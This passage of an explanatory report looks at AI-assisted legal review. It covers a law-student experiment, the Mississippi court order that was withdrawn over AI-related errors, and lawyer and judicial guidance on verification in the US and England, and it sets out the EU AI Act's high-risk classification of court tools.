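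Those students were right about 5.3 percentage points more often (a relative gain of 6.0%) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, or about 37 seconds instead of 49. But the headline figure combines two different improvements. The following counts, worked out from the published rates, cover only the defects that reviewers should have found:

| Requirement | Defects | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
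|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amounts consistent with the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

The assistant helped students make about 75 more correct decisions out of 1,428, but only eight of these were extra defects found. Most of the gain came from students no longer rejecting sound cases. Even with the assistant, they missed 14 of the 89 defects. For the most serious kind, the number found rose only from eight to nine out of 11.

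Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some accepted a wrong recommendation on cases that unaided students got right. The assistant saved the most time on facts scattered over several pages. Tracing the chain of ownership took more reasoning, and the time saved was smaller and not statistically clear. A legal argument needs more of that kind of reasoning than a checklist does, so the gains might be smaller for a brief. But the students had more time than court staff do, and they had a checklist that staff don't normally use, which may have made the unaided group unusually good.

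Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Both experiments support giving reviewers the original passage. Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

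### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025, Henry T. Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers objected two days later. According to their motion, which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes, the order relied on testimony from four people whose declarations (sworn written statements) "do not appear in the record". The order also named people who weren't parties and misquoted the law, as Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in a letter to the judge.

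Some of the false statements would have sounded plausible to anyone who hadn't read the file. For example, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the order stated that staff at Jackson State University had been told not to discuss gender theory. The state said neither the evidence nor the complaint supported this claim.

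Judge Wingate replaced the order on 23 July. On 1 August he refused to explain it further, attributing the problems to "clerical errors". In October, after the senator's letter, he gave a fuller account in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office (Wingate, 2025). He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to compile public information from the case docket, and that the court had then posted an early draft without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He didn't say in his letter which errors came from Perplexity.

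A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and his staff attach printed copies of all the cited cases to the final version. The copies guard against invented precedents, but they wouldn't have revealed the missing declarations, because declarations are evidence, not case law. Attaching the cited pages of the record would have exposed the problem, because staff would have found no such pages to print. The second clerk could also catch such an error if the review includes the record.

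### What lawyers must verify

In the United States, the main national guidance for lawyers on using AI is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024. According to *From Process to Evidence*, the opinion tells lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Earlier testing may justify less checking. But the paper notes that lawyers have little reliable evidence about how often a given tool fails at a given task.

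New York's 22 NYCRR Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document, including a person without a lawyer, must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. "Other material" is broad enough to include invented testimony. The filer's signature certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it didn't.

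The duty to exclude fabrications doesn't by itself require a search for overlooked evidence, and a general instruction to verify doesn't specify how much to check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm already had a written policy requiring independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented content.

Lawyers in England and Wales are similarly responsible for the accuracy of whatever they put before the court, according to judicial guidance updated in October 2025 and quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*.

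### What judges may delegate

The US federal courts issued interim guidance to judges in July 2025, summarised in a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces.

The courts never published the guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a September Reuters story. By then, a 24-member task force had produced 30 recommendations and more were expected within a year. Formal rules are less certain. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the rulemaking project, partly because of the burden on litigators and disagreement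 over how to define AI.

In the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), about one in three judges permitted AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. New York's state courts have an interim policy that treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. Their approval of a tool means only that it is technologically safe, not that it is good at a particular task.

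In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, said it reinforces judges' personal responsibility for all material produced in their name (UK Human Rights Blog, *The latest judicial guidance on AI*, 2025). A judge would therefore remain responsible for an order like the one in Mississippi even if a clerk had drafted it. A Courts and Tribunals Judiciary position statement of 9 October 2026 adds that AI should support judicial decision-making without replacing it.

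### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools themselves. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The category also covers tools used in some out-of-court dispute resolution, but not a law firm's tool for drafting its own briefs. High-risk systems must meet several requirements, including ones on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

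The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the boundary lies:

| What the court's system does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Searches the evidence and builds a chronology, without evaluating it | Outside the high-risk category |
| Only extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases | May qualify for an exemption as preparatory work |
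| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't assess credibility or suggest what happened |
| Drafts the reasoning or the decision | High-risk |

The third example is a search for omissions, so a court could use such a tool for part of the review without the tool falling under the high-risk rules. The tool could report that "the draft doesn't address the cleaner's testimony", but it would lose the exemption if it added that the cleaner was probably telling the truth.

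The high-risk rules won't apply to systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's guidelines on classification as a draft from May 2026 with no formal timetable for adoption. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

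The classification depends on a system's purpose and its influence on the decision, not on how often it makes mistakes. A chronology that omits the cleaner's 10.20 entry could mislead a judge as badly as a draft judgment that omits it, but only the system that wrote the draft would be classified as high-risk.
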